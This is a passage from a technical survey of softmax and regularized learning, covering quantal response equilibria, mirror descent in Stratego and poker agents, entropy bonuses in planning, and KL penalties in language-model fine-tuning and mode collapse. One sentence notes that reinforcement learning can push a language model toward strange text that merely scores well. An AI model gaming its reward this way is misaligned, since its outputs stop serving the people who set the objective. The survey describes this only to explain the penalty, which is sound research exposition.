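When players revise at the same time, the long-run states need not be Nash equilibria. Suppose both players revise at every step in a matching game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each responds to the other's last action, so a mismatched pair tends to swap actions and stay mismatched. Player 1's current action depends on player 2's previous action, which depends on player 1's action the step before that, and this chain shares no actions with the one that determines player 2's current action. In the long run, the two current actions are therefore independent and each is equally likely to be A or B, so the players miscoordinate half the time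 at every temperature. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) notes that stochastically stable states can fail to be Nash equilibria even in potential games.

### When precision stops rising on its own

In all these cases, someone outside the game sets the temperature. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) instead makes precision depend on the players' experience. Players learn to compare actions more precisely, but only while the behavior they are learning about is stable. If rising precision makes that behavior cycle, the experience they gather is no longer reliable and their precision stops growing.

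The procedure starts from uniform play at λ = 0 and raises λ in small steps. After each step, all players repeatedly replace their strategies with softmax responses to one another's latest strategies. If play settles at a locally stable QRE, the procedure raises λ again. Otherwise, the last stable λ is the limit precision, and play at that λ is the prediction. The procedure stops when a small disturbance to the equilibrium no longer shrinks from one round of responses to the next.

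Compte's simplest example is a symmetric game with these payoffs to the row player, where θ is below 1:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | θ |
| Action 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose action 4. Actions 1, 2 and 3 form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and 1 beats 3. Action 4 weakly dominates action 1, but when θ is large action 1 does nearly as well, so moderately precise players still use it often. That makes action 2 attractive, then action 3, and then action 4 again.

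| θ | Limit precision | Probability of action 4 at the limit | Stable again above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | infinite | 1 | always stable |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.43 | 3.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.62 | 0.34 | 7.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 0.30 | 29 |

Players who start with a precision of 30 could stay at the equilibrium even with θ = 0.9. Players who start from scratch stop at a precision of 2.42 and choose action 4 less than a third of the time. A QRE exists at every precision between 2.42 and 30, so tracing the equilibria would not reveal this barrier.

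Games whose only equilibrium is mixed nearly always have a barrier, because the players overreact to each other at high precision. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, the procedure stops at λ ≈ 1.66, where Row plays Top 88% of the time and Column plays Left 22% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, these frequencies are 50% and 10%.

Where the barrier lies depends heavily on the assumption that players switch completely to their new response in each round. Smooth Q-learners adjust gradually and have a stable QRE in this matching pennies game at every positive temperature, so they would have no barrier. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment raises the limit precision.

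The approach has the advantage of not needing a fitted temperature. Multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the limit precision by ten and leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, which agrees better with the payoff-scaling experiments of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber than a fixed precision λ does. In the traveler's dilemma, the limit precision corresponds to a temperature of 3.2 cents at a penalty of 10 cents and 8.3 cents at a penalty of 25. The predicted average claims broadly match the experiment of Capra and colleagues at low penalties but are too high at large ones. At large penalties the barrier is thin, spanning only λ = 0.04 to 0.07 at a penalty of 80 cents, and Compte finds that small random errors in carrying out choices remove it.

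### Exact equilibrium at a fixed temperature

People who build game-playing systems usually want the Nash equilibrium itself, because in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. Learners at zero temperature tend to cycle around the equilibrium without converging. At a positive temperature they converge, but to a QRE that a strong opponent can exploit.

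Magnetic mirror descent deals with the cycling. It comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. At each step, an agent with current policy p chooses the new policy p′ that maximizes

Σ p′(a)v(a) − T·KL(p′‖r) − (1/η)·KL(p′‖p).

The reference policy r is called the "magnet", and the step size η limits how far one update can move the policy. The solution is p′(a) proportional to (p(a)·r(a)^(Tη)·exp(ηv(a)))^(1/(1+Tη)). Setting p′ = p gives the softmax weighted by r.

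The paper proves that if both players of a zero-sum matrix game update this way, their strategies converge to the regularized equilibrium, and the divergence from it shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηT per step. The proof requires η to be at most T/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, so the guaranteed convergence slows sharply as T falls. With the largest permitted η, the divergence is guaranteed to shrink a thousandfold within about 700 steps when T is a tenth of L, and within about 69,000 when T is a hundredth of L.

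Agents can keep T well above zero and update the reference policy instead. In each round, they solve the KL-penalized game and use its solution as the next reference. If a reference r that gives every action positive probability is its own solution, then r(a) is proportional to r(a)exp(v(a)/T), which is possible only if all of a player's actions have the same value. No player can then gain by switching, so r is a Nash equilibrium, and the penalty there is zero.

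For an example, suppose Row wins 2 from Column if both pick their first action, 1 if both pick their second, and nothing otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium each picks the first action a third of the time. The table starts from uniform references and keeps T at 0.2. Exploitability is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best replies:

| Round | Row's first action | Column's first action | Exploitability |
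|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.303 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.335 | 0.004 |

With a fixed reference, play would stay at the strategies of round 1.

The general argument is short. Let r be a player's reference, s the new solution and n a Nash equilibrium strategy. Since ln(s(a)/r(a)) equals v(a)/T minus a constant,

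KL(n‖r) − KL(n‖s) − KL(s‖r) = (1/T) Σ (n(a) − s(a))v(a).

In a zero-sum game, the right-hand sides for the two players add up to 1/T times the difference between what Row's equilibrium strategy earns against Column's s and what Row's s earns against Column's equilibrium strategy. The first payoff is at least the value of the game and the second is at most that value, so the difference can't be negative. Each round therefore brings the players at least KL(s‖r) closer to every Nash equilibrium, until the solution s equals the reference r.

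Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, use this kind of argument to prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium, assuming that each round is solved exactly and that some equilibrium gives every pure strategy positive probability. They give no bound on the number of rounds. The proof also requires the game to be zero-sum. In the stag hunt, the same procedure started from uniform play converges to everyone hunting hare.

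The penalty stays fixed, but the agent becomes more precise relative to its original reference policy r. After k rounds, its policy is proportional to r(a)exp((v₁(a) + … + vₖ(a))/T), where vᵢ(a) is the value of action a in round i. If the values never changed, this would be the softmax policy at temperature T/k.

The original reference can therefore still influence the result when there are many equilibria, much as it determined the split between tied actions for a single agent. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this in Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a family of equilibria in which the first player bluffs with the jack anywhere from never to a third of the time. Starting from a uniform reference, the learner bluffed 18.3% of the time, close to the 20.1% of the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Starting from a reference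 at a chosen member of the family, it stayed within 0.6 percentage points of that member on average. Steering failed in part of one of the other games, where a target of 0.32 produced 0.186. All these equilibria do equally well against a perfect opponent, so the choice matters only against opponents who make mistakes.

### Stratego and poker

In Stratego each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, so there are vastly more hidden positions than in poker. DeepNash, the first program to play it at expert level, used a moving reference policy. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) add a penalty for departing from the reference to the rewards, let self-play run until it roughly settles, make the resulting policy the next reference, and repeat. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon platform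 and placed third in its rankings. Like any softmax policy, it occasionally made bad moves, so the team cut off low-probability actions during the last part of training and again at play time.

Later work has studied the parts of this loop separately. Yu and colleagues replaced DeepNash's update rule with standard policy-gradient training. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, their agent beat one trained with DeepNash's method by about 0.10 per game and one trained with magnetic mirror descent by about 0.11. When they gave DeepNash's method a standard update rule too, most of its disadvantage in the larger games disappeared, which suggests that the moving reference was not the weak point. Their proof doesn't cover the practical version, which uses neural networks and stops each round early.

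How often the reference is replaced also matters, because an old one pulls the agent back toward outdated play. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compared a reference replaced every 200 updates with a running average of past policies of the same average age. Training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with periodic replacement and in none with the running average. A periodically replaced reference is most outdated just before replacement, when it is twice its average age. Replacing it more often removed the difference, and the two methods performed equally well at their best settings. The penalty also helps when actions are continuous, such as bet sizes in poker. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reports that the penalty cut exploitability at least tenfold in small games with continuous actions.

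The strongest Stratego program, Ataraxos, lowers the temperature during training. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepNash. The reference policy for moves stays fixed throughout and picks a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty for leaving this reference shrinks gradually during training, and so does the size of the updates, which keeps the learning stable as the temperature falls. When the penalty shrank too slowly, the program remained weak. When it shrank too fast, early progress was rapid, but the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.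 During play, the program searches ahead from sampled guesses about the hidden pieces and then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current move.

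## A single agent that plans over many steps with an entropy bonus

Even with no other players to respond to, an agent's action values change with the temperature T if it receives an entropy bonus at every step. The value of an action then includes future bonuses, so a state that leaves many good actions open is worth more than one that leaves few. This extra value is proportional to T and vanishes as T goes to zero. But the policy depends on values divided by T, so the bonuses still affect how the agent chooses among tied actions in the limit.

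### The soft Bellman equation

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state x, takes an action a, receives a reward R(x, a) and moves to a next state x′, which may be random. A reward k steps away is weighted by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. An exact planner sets the value of an action equal to its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state equal to the value of its best action. These two conditions form the Bellman equation.

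With an entropy bonus, the log-sum-exp of the action values takes the place of the maximum:

q(x, a) = R(x, a) + γE[V(x′)]

V(x) = T ln Σ exp(q(x, a)/T).

The reason is the result from the first section that T ln Σ exp(v(a)/T) is the highest total of expected value and entropy bonus that one choice can yield. At the last step of a plan, V(x) is therefore the best the agent can do from state x. Discounting it and adding the reward of the step before gives the action values at that earlier step, where the same result applies again, and so on back to the start. The best policy takes action a with probability exp((q(x, a) − V(x))/T), and V(x) is the soft value of the state. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, each exponential is weighted by r(a|x), the probability of a under the reference policy in state x:

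V(x) = T ln Σ r(a|x) exp(q(x, a)/T).

A problem that never ends has no last step to work back from, but the equation still has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Jhaveri and colleagues prove this for both finite and continuous problems. If two sets of estimates differ by at most δ, applying the equation to both gives new estimates that differ by at most γδ, so repeating the calculation shrinks any error toward zero.

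### Two doors with equal prizes

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to nine buttons and the second leads to one. Every button gives a reward of 1, with no discounting, so an exact maximizer is indifferent between the doors.

With an entropy bonus, the soft value is 1 + T ln 9 behind the first door and 1 behind the second. The gap is T ln 9, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the first door at every temperature, and therefore also in the zero-temperature limit. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference, the soft value behind the first door is T ln(9 × (1/9) × exp(1/T)) = 1, so the odds are 1 to 1.

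Without discounting or random transitions, the probabilities of a plan's steps multiply to give the plan a probability proportional to exp(total reward/T). The ten optimal plans here are therefore equally likely, and nine of them go through the first door. A KL penalty also multiplies each plan's weight by its probability under the reference policy, which is 1/18 for each of those nine plans and 1/2 for the tenth.

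The two forms of regularization can favour opposite doors. If only three of the nine buttons pay 1 and the rest pay nothing, the soft value behind the first door is close to 1 + T ln 3 with an entropy bonus, and the limiting odds are 3 to 1 for the first door. With a KL penalty, the soft value is close to 1 − T ln 3, and the limiting odds are 3 to 1 for the second door. An entropy bonus favours states with many good actions, while a KL penalty with a uniform reference favours states where a large share of the actions are good. The two give the same policy when every state has the same number of actions and every plan has the same length, since the bonus and the penalty then differ by a constant.

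Random transitions change how the number of paying buttons affects the odds. Suppose the first door is equally likely to lead to nine paying buttons or to one. The soft Bellman equation averages the soft values, which contain the logarithms of these numbers, so the odds of choosing that door are 3 to 1, from the geometric mean, rather than 5 to 1, from the ordinary average.

### The limit policy in a finite problem

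The same calculation works for any problem with finitely many states and actions. At low temperature, write the soft value as V°(x) + T·h(x), where V° is the exact optimal value and the remaining error is exponentially small. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation with a KL penalty gives

h(x) = ln Σ r(a|x) exp(γE[h(x′)]),

where the sum runs over the optimal actions only. The temperature has cancelled. In the limit, each optimal action has probability proportional to r(a|x) exp(γE[h(x′)]), so the split depends on the reference policy and also on what the agent can do afterwards.

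Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the limit exists and is the optimal policy with the smallest total KL divergence from the reference, discounted and summed over steps. They require only that some optimal policy has a finite divergence. Any exactly optimal policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy at temperature T, so the temperature-T policy can match it on the regularized objective only if its divergence is no larger. Any limit of the regularized policies therefore has the smallest divergence among optimal policies, and there is only one such policy because the divergence is strictly convex.

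The paper demonstrates the effect in a problem with three states and two actions, with a uniform reference and γ = 0.9. In one state, both actions are optimal. As the temperature fell, the policy estimated by soft Q-learning, which learns soft values from experience, collapsed onto one of these two actions.

The exact policy can't collapse completely. One of the paper's lemmas bounds the distance between an action's soft value and its optimal value by γ/(1 − γ) × T ln(1/p), where p is a lower bound on the reference probability of the best actions. Here γ = 0.9 and p is at least one half, so the bound is 9T ln 2. The soft values of the tied actions differ by at most that much, so the odds between them are at most 2⁹, or 512 to 1. The less likely action therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.19%, which would be hard to see in a plot but doesn't disappear as the temperature is lowered further.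 Odds of 512 to 1 arise if one action leads to a state where both actions stay optimal forever and the other leads to a state where only one ever is. With γ = 0.99, the same structure would give odds of 2⁹⁹ to 1, and the policy would in practice collapse.

### Planning at one temperature and acting at another

Jhaveri and colleagues propose a way to keep later freedom from influencing the split between tied actions. The agent computes its soft values at a temperature σ, then chooses actions by softmax at a higher temperature T, with σ/T going to zero as T does (for example, σ = T²). The soft values of tied actions differ by at most order σ, so the difference vanishes even after division by T. In the worst case for the three-state problem, the odds are 2^(9σ/T). With σ = T², that is 1.87 to 1 at T = 0.1 and 1.06 to 1 at T = 0.01.

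The limit is then the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions and rescaled, as for a single choice. In the three-state experiment, this method gave the two tied actions equal probability. The policy it produces is not optimal for the regularized problem at any positive temperature, and the paper doesn't establish how low the two temperatures must be for a given accuracy.

The difference matters if the reference policy is supposed to discourage an action. Suppose the reference takes an unwanted action 1% of the time, and that this action is tied for best with an alternative. After the unwanted action, following the reference is optimal from then on. After the alternative, the agent must always take one particular action that the reference takes half the time. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary limit gives the unwanted action a probability of 84%, because avoiding it means departing from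 the reference at every later step. The two-temperature method gives it 1%. Jhaveri and colleagues describe this kind of case and point out that the ordinary limit can make the unwanted action's probability arbitrarily high.

Optimal policies can also differ in risk. In the paper's second experiment, one action always returns 2, and another returns 4 or 0 with equal chance. The planning temperature fell from 0.1 to 10⁻⁹. When the agent acted at that same temperature, the estimates reached different distributions of returns in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, though each belonged to an optimal policy. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Dividing a rounding error of that size by 10⁻⁹ changes the exponent by more than 100, so rounding alone can decide between tied actions. In the two-temperature version, the acting temperature was the square root of the planning temperature,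 which ended at about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the same error changes the exponent by only about 0.004.

### Continuous actions

For continuous problems, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the soft values converge to the best values available without actions that have probability zero under the reference, which may be lower than the optimal values. In the first section's example with a reward at exactly one half, the agent misses the only good action. In a longer plan, missing such an action also lowers the value of every earlier state that leads to it. The soft values do converge to the optimal ones if the reference covers all actions and the rewards and transitions are smooth enough to make the optimal values continuous.

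Nobody has proved that the policy converges in general. The theorem for finite problems concerns how often each state-action pair occurs. Even if those frequencies converged in a continuous problem, the action probabilities within each state might not. The two-temperature method has a convergence theorem for continuous actions, but it requires the reference to give the exactly optimal actions at least some fixed positive probability in every state. A value function with a single peak violates this condition under a uniform reference, because a single point has probability zero.

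A variant of the two doors shows what can happen. Behind each door the agent now picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the payoff is 1 − c(a − ½)². With a uniform reference and a low temperature, the soft value is approximately

1 + (T/2) ln(πT/c).

If c is 1 behind the first door and 100 behind the second, the limiting odds are 10 to 1 for the first, because its peak is flatter and small errors reduce the payoff less. If instead every number behind the second door has a payoff of 1, while c stays at 1 behind the first, the odds of taking the first door are √(πT) to 1. The agent takes it 15% of the time at T = 0.01, 1.7% of the time at T = 0.0001, and never in the limit, although it is an optimal choice. This collapse is exact, unlike the one in the three-state problem.

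### Near-ties and the length of the plan

With exact ties, the agent loses no reward by preferring the option with more freedom. With near-ties it does. Suppose one route is worth 1 and leaves no freedom along the way, while another is worth 0.9 and has k steps, each with m equally good actions. With an entropy bonus and no discounting, the soft values are 1 and 0.9 + Tk ln m, so the agent prefers the worse route whenever T is above

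0.1/(k ln m).

The table uses m = 4:

| Steps k | Temperature at which the preference flips | Probability of the better route at T = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | above 99.9999% |
| 10 | 0.0072 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.00072 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.000072 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |

In a single choice between 1 and 0.9, a temperature of T = 0.005 is very low, because the difference of 0.1 is 20T. Over k = 100 steps, the agent almost always takes the worse route at the same temperature. The agent switches routes abruptly as the temperature rises, taking the better route 99% of the time at T = 0.00070 and 1% of the time at T = 0.00075.

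The value lost has a bound similar to the one in the first section. Over k steps with n actions each, the loss is at most Tk ln n. Because this bound grows with k, it can be as high as 0.1 even at a temperature below 0.001 if there are enough steps. Discounting limits the growth, because the entropy bonuses over infinitely many steps add up to at most T ln n/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this equals the bound for 100 undiscounted steps.

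The horizon matters so much because the entropy bonus grows with the length of the route while the reward gap stays at 0.1. If the worse route lost 0.1 at every step, the gap would grow along with the bonus, and the preference would flip at T = 0.1/ln m, about 0.07, for any k. Long plans with a single reward at the end are therefore the most sensitive to temperature.

A KL penalty with a uniform reference can produce the same flip. If the better route also offers four actions at each of its k steps but only one of them is good, following it incurs a penalty of Tk ln 4. If the good action is the only one available at each step, there is no penalty and no flip.

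### Tasks in which the bonus misleads

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) argues that this preference for freedom explains failures in robot control. Keeping a drone or a fast vehicle on course can require precise actions at a few critical moments. Once the machine can no longer recover, all actions are about equally bad, so the agent can act randomly and collect the full entropy bonus.

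The paper's smallest example has two steps, and each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if its next action is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every action earns −1. With continuous actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, so it depends on the width of the range of good actions rather than their number. At T = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft value of a first action is −0.60 if it leads to the good state and −0.30 if it leads to the bad one.

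Zhang and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses an entropy bonus, settled on an action in the middle of the bad half. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they ran without a bonus, settled in the good half. The soft values alone don't explain SAC's result, because an exact softmax policy would choose the bad half only 57% of the time. SAC's policy is a single bell curve squeezed into the allowed range, so it can't exactly reproduce a split between two flat regions.

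The preference flips at T = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87, where 2 is the difference in achievable reward and 10 is the ratio of the widths. That is a high temperature for rewards of this size. In the paper's control experiments, SAC ran at a temperature of 0.2, which would be low enough to avoid the flip in the two-step example. But if the good outcome required five such precise actions in a row, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, and a temperature of 0.2 would be high enough to flip the preference.

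The paper also proves that any problem with continuous actions can be modified so that an entropy bonus misleads the agent. The modification inserts a new state before each successor of a given state. One range of actions in the new state leads to the original successor, and another leads to a dead end. Widening the dead-end range raises the new state's soft value without making the dead end attractive to an exact maximizer, and narrowing the useful range lowers the soft value. With suitable widths and dead-end rewards, the softmax agent will follow any chosen policy in the original state, while the exactly optimal policy stays the same. Doing this at every state can reduce the softmax agent's value to that of the worst possible policy.

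For each temperature, the construction gives a problem that misleads the agent. But in any one of these problems, a low enough temperature would bring the agent's value back toward the best that the reference allows.

The control experiments covered six tasks with five training runs per algorithm. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and making a small four-legged robot walk. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and hopping. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with the realistic one.

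SAC and PPO differ in much more than the entropy bonus, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by training a second value estimate on the same data without the bonus. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values, which include the bonus, were highest for a central action that took it further off. The plain values were highest in a small region of actions that braked and steered it back. Changing SAC to use the plain values wherever the two estimates differed strongly improved its performance on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. SAC with automatic temperature adjustment during training, a common remedy, did better on some of the difficult tasks but never outperformed PPO.

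In the tasks where SAC did better, the distortion helped it explore. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving toward the goal brought an immediate reward. SAC's hopping robot leaned forward even though the plain values of doing so were low at the time, and it later learned a better gait.

### The case for robustness

Another argument for entropy bonuses applies even after training has finished. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an agent trained with such a bonus does well in the worst case over a set of altered problems.

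Suppose an agent makes a single choice among n actions. An adversary sees the agent's policy p and may lower the reward of each action a by c(a), which can be negative, as long as the average of exp(c(a)/T) over the n actions is at most 1. The most damaging choice is c(a) = T ln(n·p(a)), which lowers the rewards of actions the agent takes often and raises the others. This reduces the agent's expected reward by exactly T·KL(p‖uniform). Maximizing expected reward minus T·KL(p‖uniform) is therefore the same as maximizing worst-case expected reward.

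Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions worth 2 and 1. At T = 1, a softmax agent takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response makes both actions worth 1.62, so the agent gets 1.62. An agent that always takes the better action gets 2 without the adversary but 1.31 against it.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for plans of many steps, reward plus entropy bonus equals the worst expected reward over a set of reward functions that are not too far below the original. Their result for changes in how the world responds to actions is weaker. It gives only a lower bound on performance, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward based on the logarithm of the original reward and the randomness of the transitions. The set of changes it covers grows with the policy's entropy. They stress that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy coefficients,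 so this kind of guarantee weakens as the temperature goes to zero.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse. For any set of possible reward functions, there is a reward whose entropy-regularized policy is the most robust choice. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

The 2021 experiments changed the tasks after training. In one, a robot arm had to insert a peg while a search procedure looked for the worst position of the hole. With small shifts, agents trained with and without the bonus both succeeded nearly every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. In another task, the experimenters moved a puck while the robot was pushing it, and only the agent with the largest entropy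 coefficient coped with large displacements.

A maximum-entropy agent also acts more randomly in some states than in others. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, the agent moved precisely at first and more randomly later. It often got around an obstacle that was absent in training. An agent trained without the bonus could get past the obstacle if the experimenters added constant noise to its actions, but then it entered the costly regions.

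These results and those of Zhang and colleagues are compatible. In the near-tie example, an adversary with the powers described above could lower the reward of the better route by T ln 4 at each of its k steps, because the agent must take one particular action each time. Once Tk ln 4 exceeds 0.1, the worse route is the safer choice against that adversary. If the world is exactly as the agent modelled it, the agent has given up 0.1 in reward for protection it didn't need. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on their training tasks, where such protection has little value, while Eysenbach and Levine altered the tasks in ways that make it useful.

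### A softmax rule that allows two answers

One could avoid rewarding the agent for having more choices later by applying softmax to plain values, which include only the expected reward under the agent's own noisy policy. This is the single-agent version of the agent QRE from the section on ties. In the original two-door problem, it gives each door a probability of 1/2 because every button gives the same reward.

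Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train robot controllers toward a target of this kind. In states from which the robot can stay safe, the target is a softmax over plain expected reward, restricted to actions that a learned estimate classifies as safe. Their derivation holds the value estimates fixed during each update. When the values and the policy must be consistent with each other, there may be more than one solution.

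In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kavosh Asadi and Michael Littman examined an operator already in common use, usually called the Boltzmann softmax. This operator replaces the log-sum-exp with the average of the action values weighted by their softmax probabilities. Their example has a single state in which the agent must decide, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. At a precision of around 17, repeated updates can settle on either of two sets of values, depending on where they start.

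Rounder numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. An agent can leave and collect 1, which ends the problem, or stay, collect 0.02 and face the same choice again. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 2, so staying is optimal. If the agent leaves with probability p at each step, the advantage of staying once more is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99p). As in the stag hunt, it is easier to solve for the precision than for the policy:

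λ = (1 + 99p) ln((1 − p)/p).

| T | Probability of leaving | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.474 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.445 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.995 |
| 0.03 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.00 |

Staying is worthwhile only if the agent keeps staying. An agent that is likely to leave at the next step gains almost nothing by staying now, so it leaves nearly half the time, and its low estimate of the value of staying is correct. If the agent is likely to stay, its high estimate is also correct. Its choices at different times form a coordination problem like the stag hunt, even though there is only one agent. At T = 0.1, repeated updates that start from a value of 0 converge to 1.01, while updates that start from 2 converge to 1.995. A third solution, between these two, is unstable. All three exist for temperatures between about 0.035 and 0.134. Below that range only the nearly optimal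 solution remains, and above it only the poor one.

The soft Bellman equation has a single solution here at every temperature. At T = 0.1 the soft value is about 2.00, and the agent almost never leaves.

Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax as an alternative to the Boltzmann softmax. It restores uniqueness by taking T times the logarithm of the average of exp(q/T) over the actions, which equals the soft value with a KL penalty and a uniform reference. The agent then acts by softmax, with the temperature in each state chosen so that its expected action value equals the mellowmax value. Mellowmax also brings back the bias toward freedom, since the value of a route falls by about T ln m at every step where only one of m actions is good.

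## Language models trained with a penalty for leaving the original model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is a policy whose state is the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses to prompts and a reward function scores them. The score may come from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgments, or from a program that checks the final answer. This training can push the model toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, using the model before reinforcement learning as the reference policy.

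### The exact optimum and a rare best response

Treat each whole response y to a prompt as a single action with reward R(y). The optimum is then the reference-weighted softmax policy from the first section:

p(y) = r(y) exp(R(y)/T) / Z.

Papers on language models usually write β for T. Working token by token with soft values gives the same policy, as it did in the previous section for plans without random transitions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

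Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so comparing kinds of response is more useful. If all responses of one kind earn the same reward, the formula also holds for the kind as a whole, with r as its total reference probability.

Suppose the best kind of response earns 1 but has a reference probability of one in a million, while the original model nearly always gives a common kind that earns 0.9. The odds of the best kind against the common one are 10⁻⁶ × exp(0.1/T), which reach one only at T = 0.1/ln(10⁶), or about 0.0072:

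| T | Probability of the best kind |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.02 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 2.2% |
| 0.0072 | about 50% |
| 0.005 | 99.8% |

At T = 0.01 the reward gap is 10T, which would make the better response almost certain if the reference were uniform. In general, two kinds of response are equally likely when T equals the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of their reference odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this condition in a small simulation. The better response earned 1 instead of 0.75 but was about seven times rarer under the reference, so the preference should have flipped at T ≈ 0.132, and it did flip between 0.15 and 0.10.

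### When many responses earn the top reward

A program that checks answers typically gives one reward for any correct response and another for any incorrect one, so many responses tie for the top reward. As with tied actions in general, the odds between these responses are the same as under the reference model at every temperature.

For example, suppose the original model solves a problem by a standard method in 30% of attempts and by an unusual method in 2%, and fails in 68%. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal policy at T = 0.1 fails about once in 10,000 attempts and uses the unusual method 6.2% of the time. In the zero-temperature limit, it never fails and uses the unusual method 6.25% of the time, so the standard method is still 15 times as likely as the unusual one.

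Sampling repeatedly from the original model and discarding every wrong response produces this limit without any training. In the limit, the probability of each next token is proportional to its original probability times the original model's chance of answering correctly after that token. If one opening step is twice as likely as another to lead to a correct answer, its odds relative to the other are twice what they were in the original model.

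### The case that the objective itself causes mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a trained model gives nearly all its probability to one kind of good response, even though others exist. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is often the optimal solution to the training problem, whereas many researchers attribute it to poor exploration or to the direction of the KL divergence. If rewards differ slightly and the penalty is weak, the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. At T = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the original model produces odds of more than 10⁴³ to one. If rewards are equal, the responses keep their relative probabilities from the original model, however uneven those are.

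*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms keep the probability of every action above zero. The paper presents this as preventing mode collapse, which seems to contradict the preceding point. But a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies the condition and will, in practice, never be sampled.

Reversing the divergence, so that the penalty is T·KL(r‖p), changes the formula but doesn't remove the problem. The optimum becomes

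p(y) = T·r(y)/(Λ − R(y)),

where the constant Λ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses again keep their original odds. In the one-in-a-million example, the crossover moves up to T ≈ 0.05, and below that the common response fades more gradually, with a probability of about 10T. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some popular training methods may estimate this reversed penalty by accident.

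The simplest experiment asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose "1" or "2" at random, and rewarded either answer if it was in the right format. With penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the original model favored. The theory predicts less collapse, because the exact optimum would have kept the original odds between the two answers. A minority of runs settled on "2", the less likely answer, which the exact optimum would never have done.

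The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It picks a good response z that the original model finds likely, and gives every other response y above a quality threshold the reward

R(z) + T ln(r(z)/r(y)).

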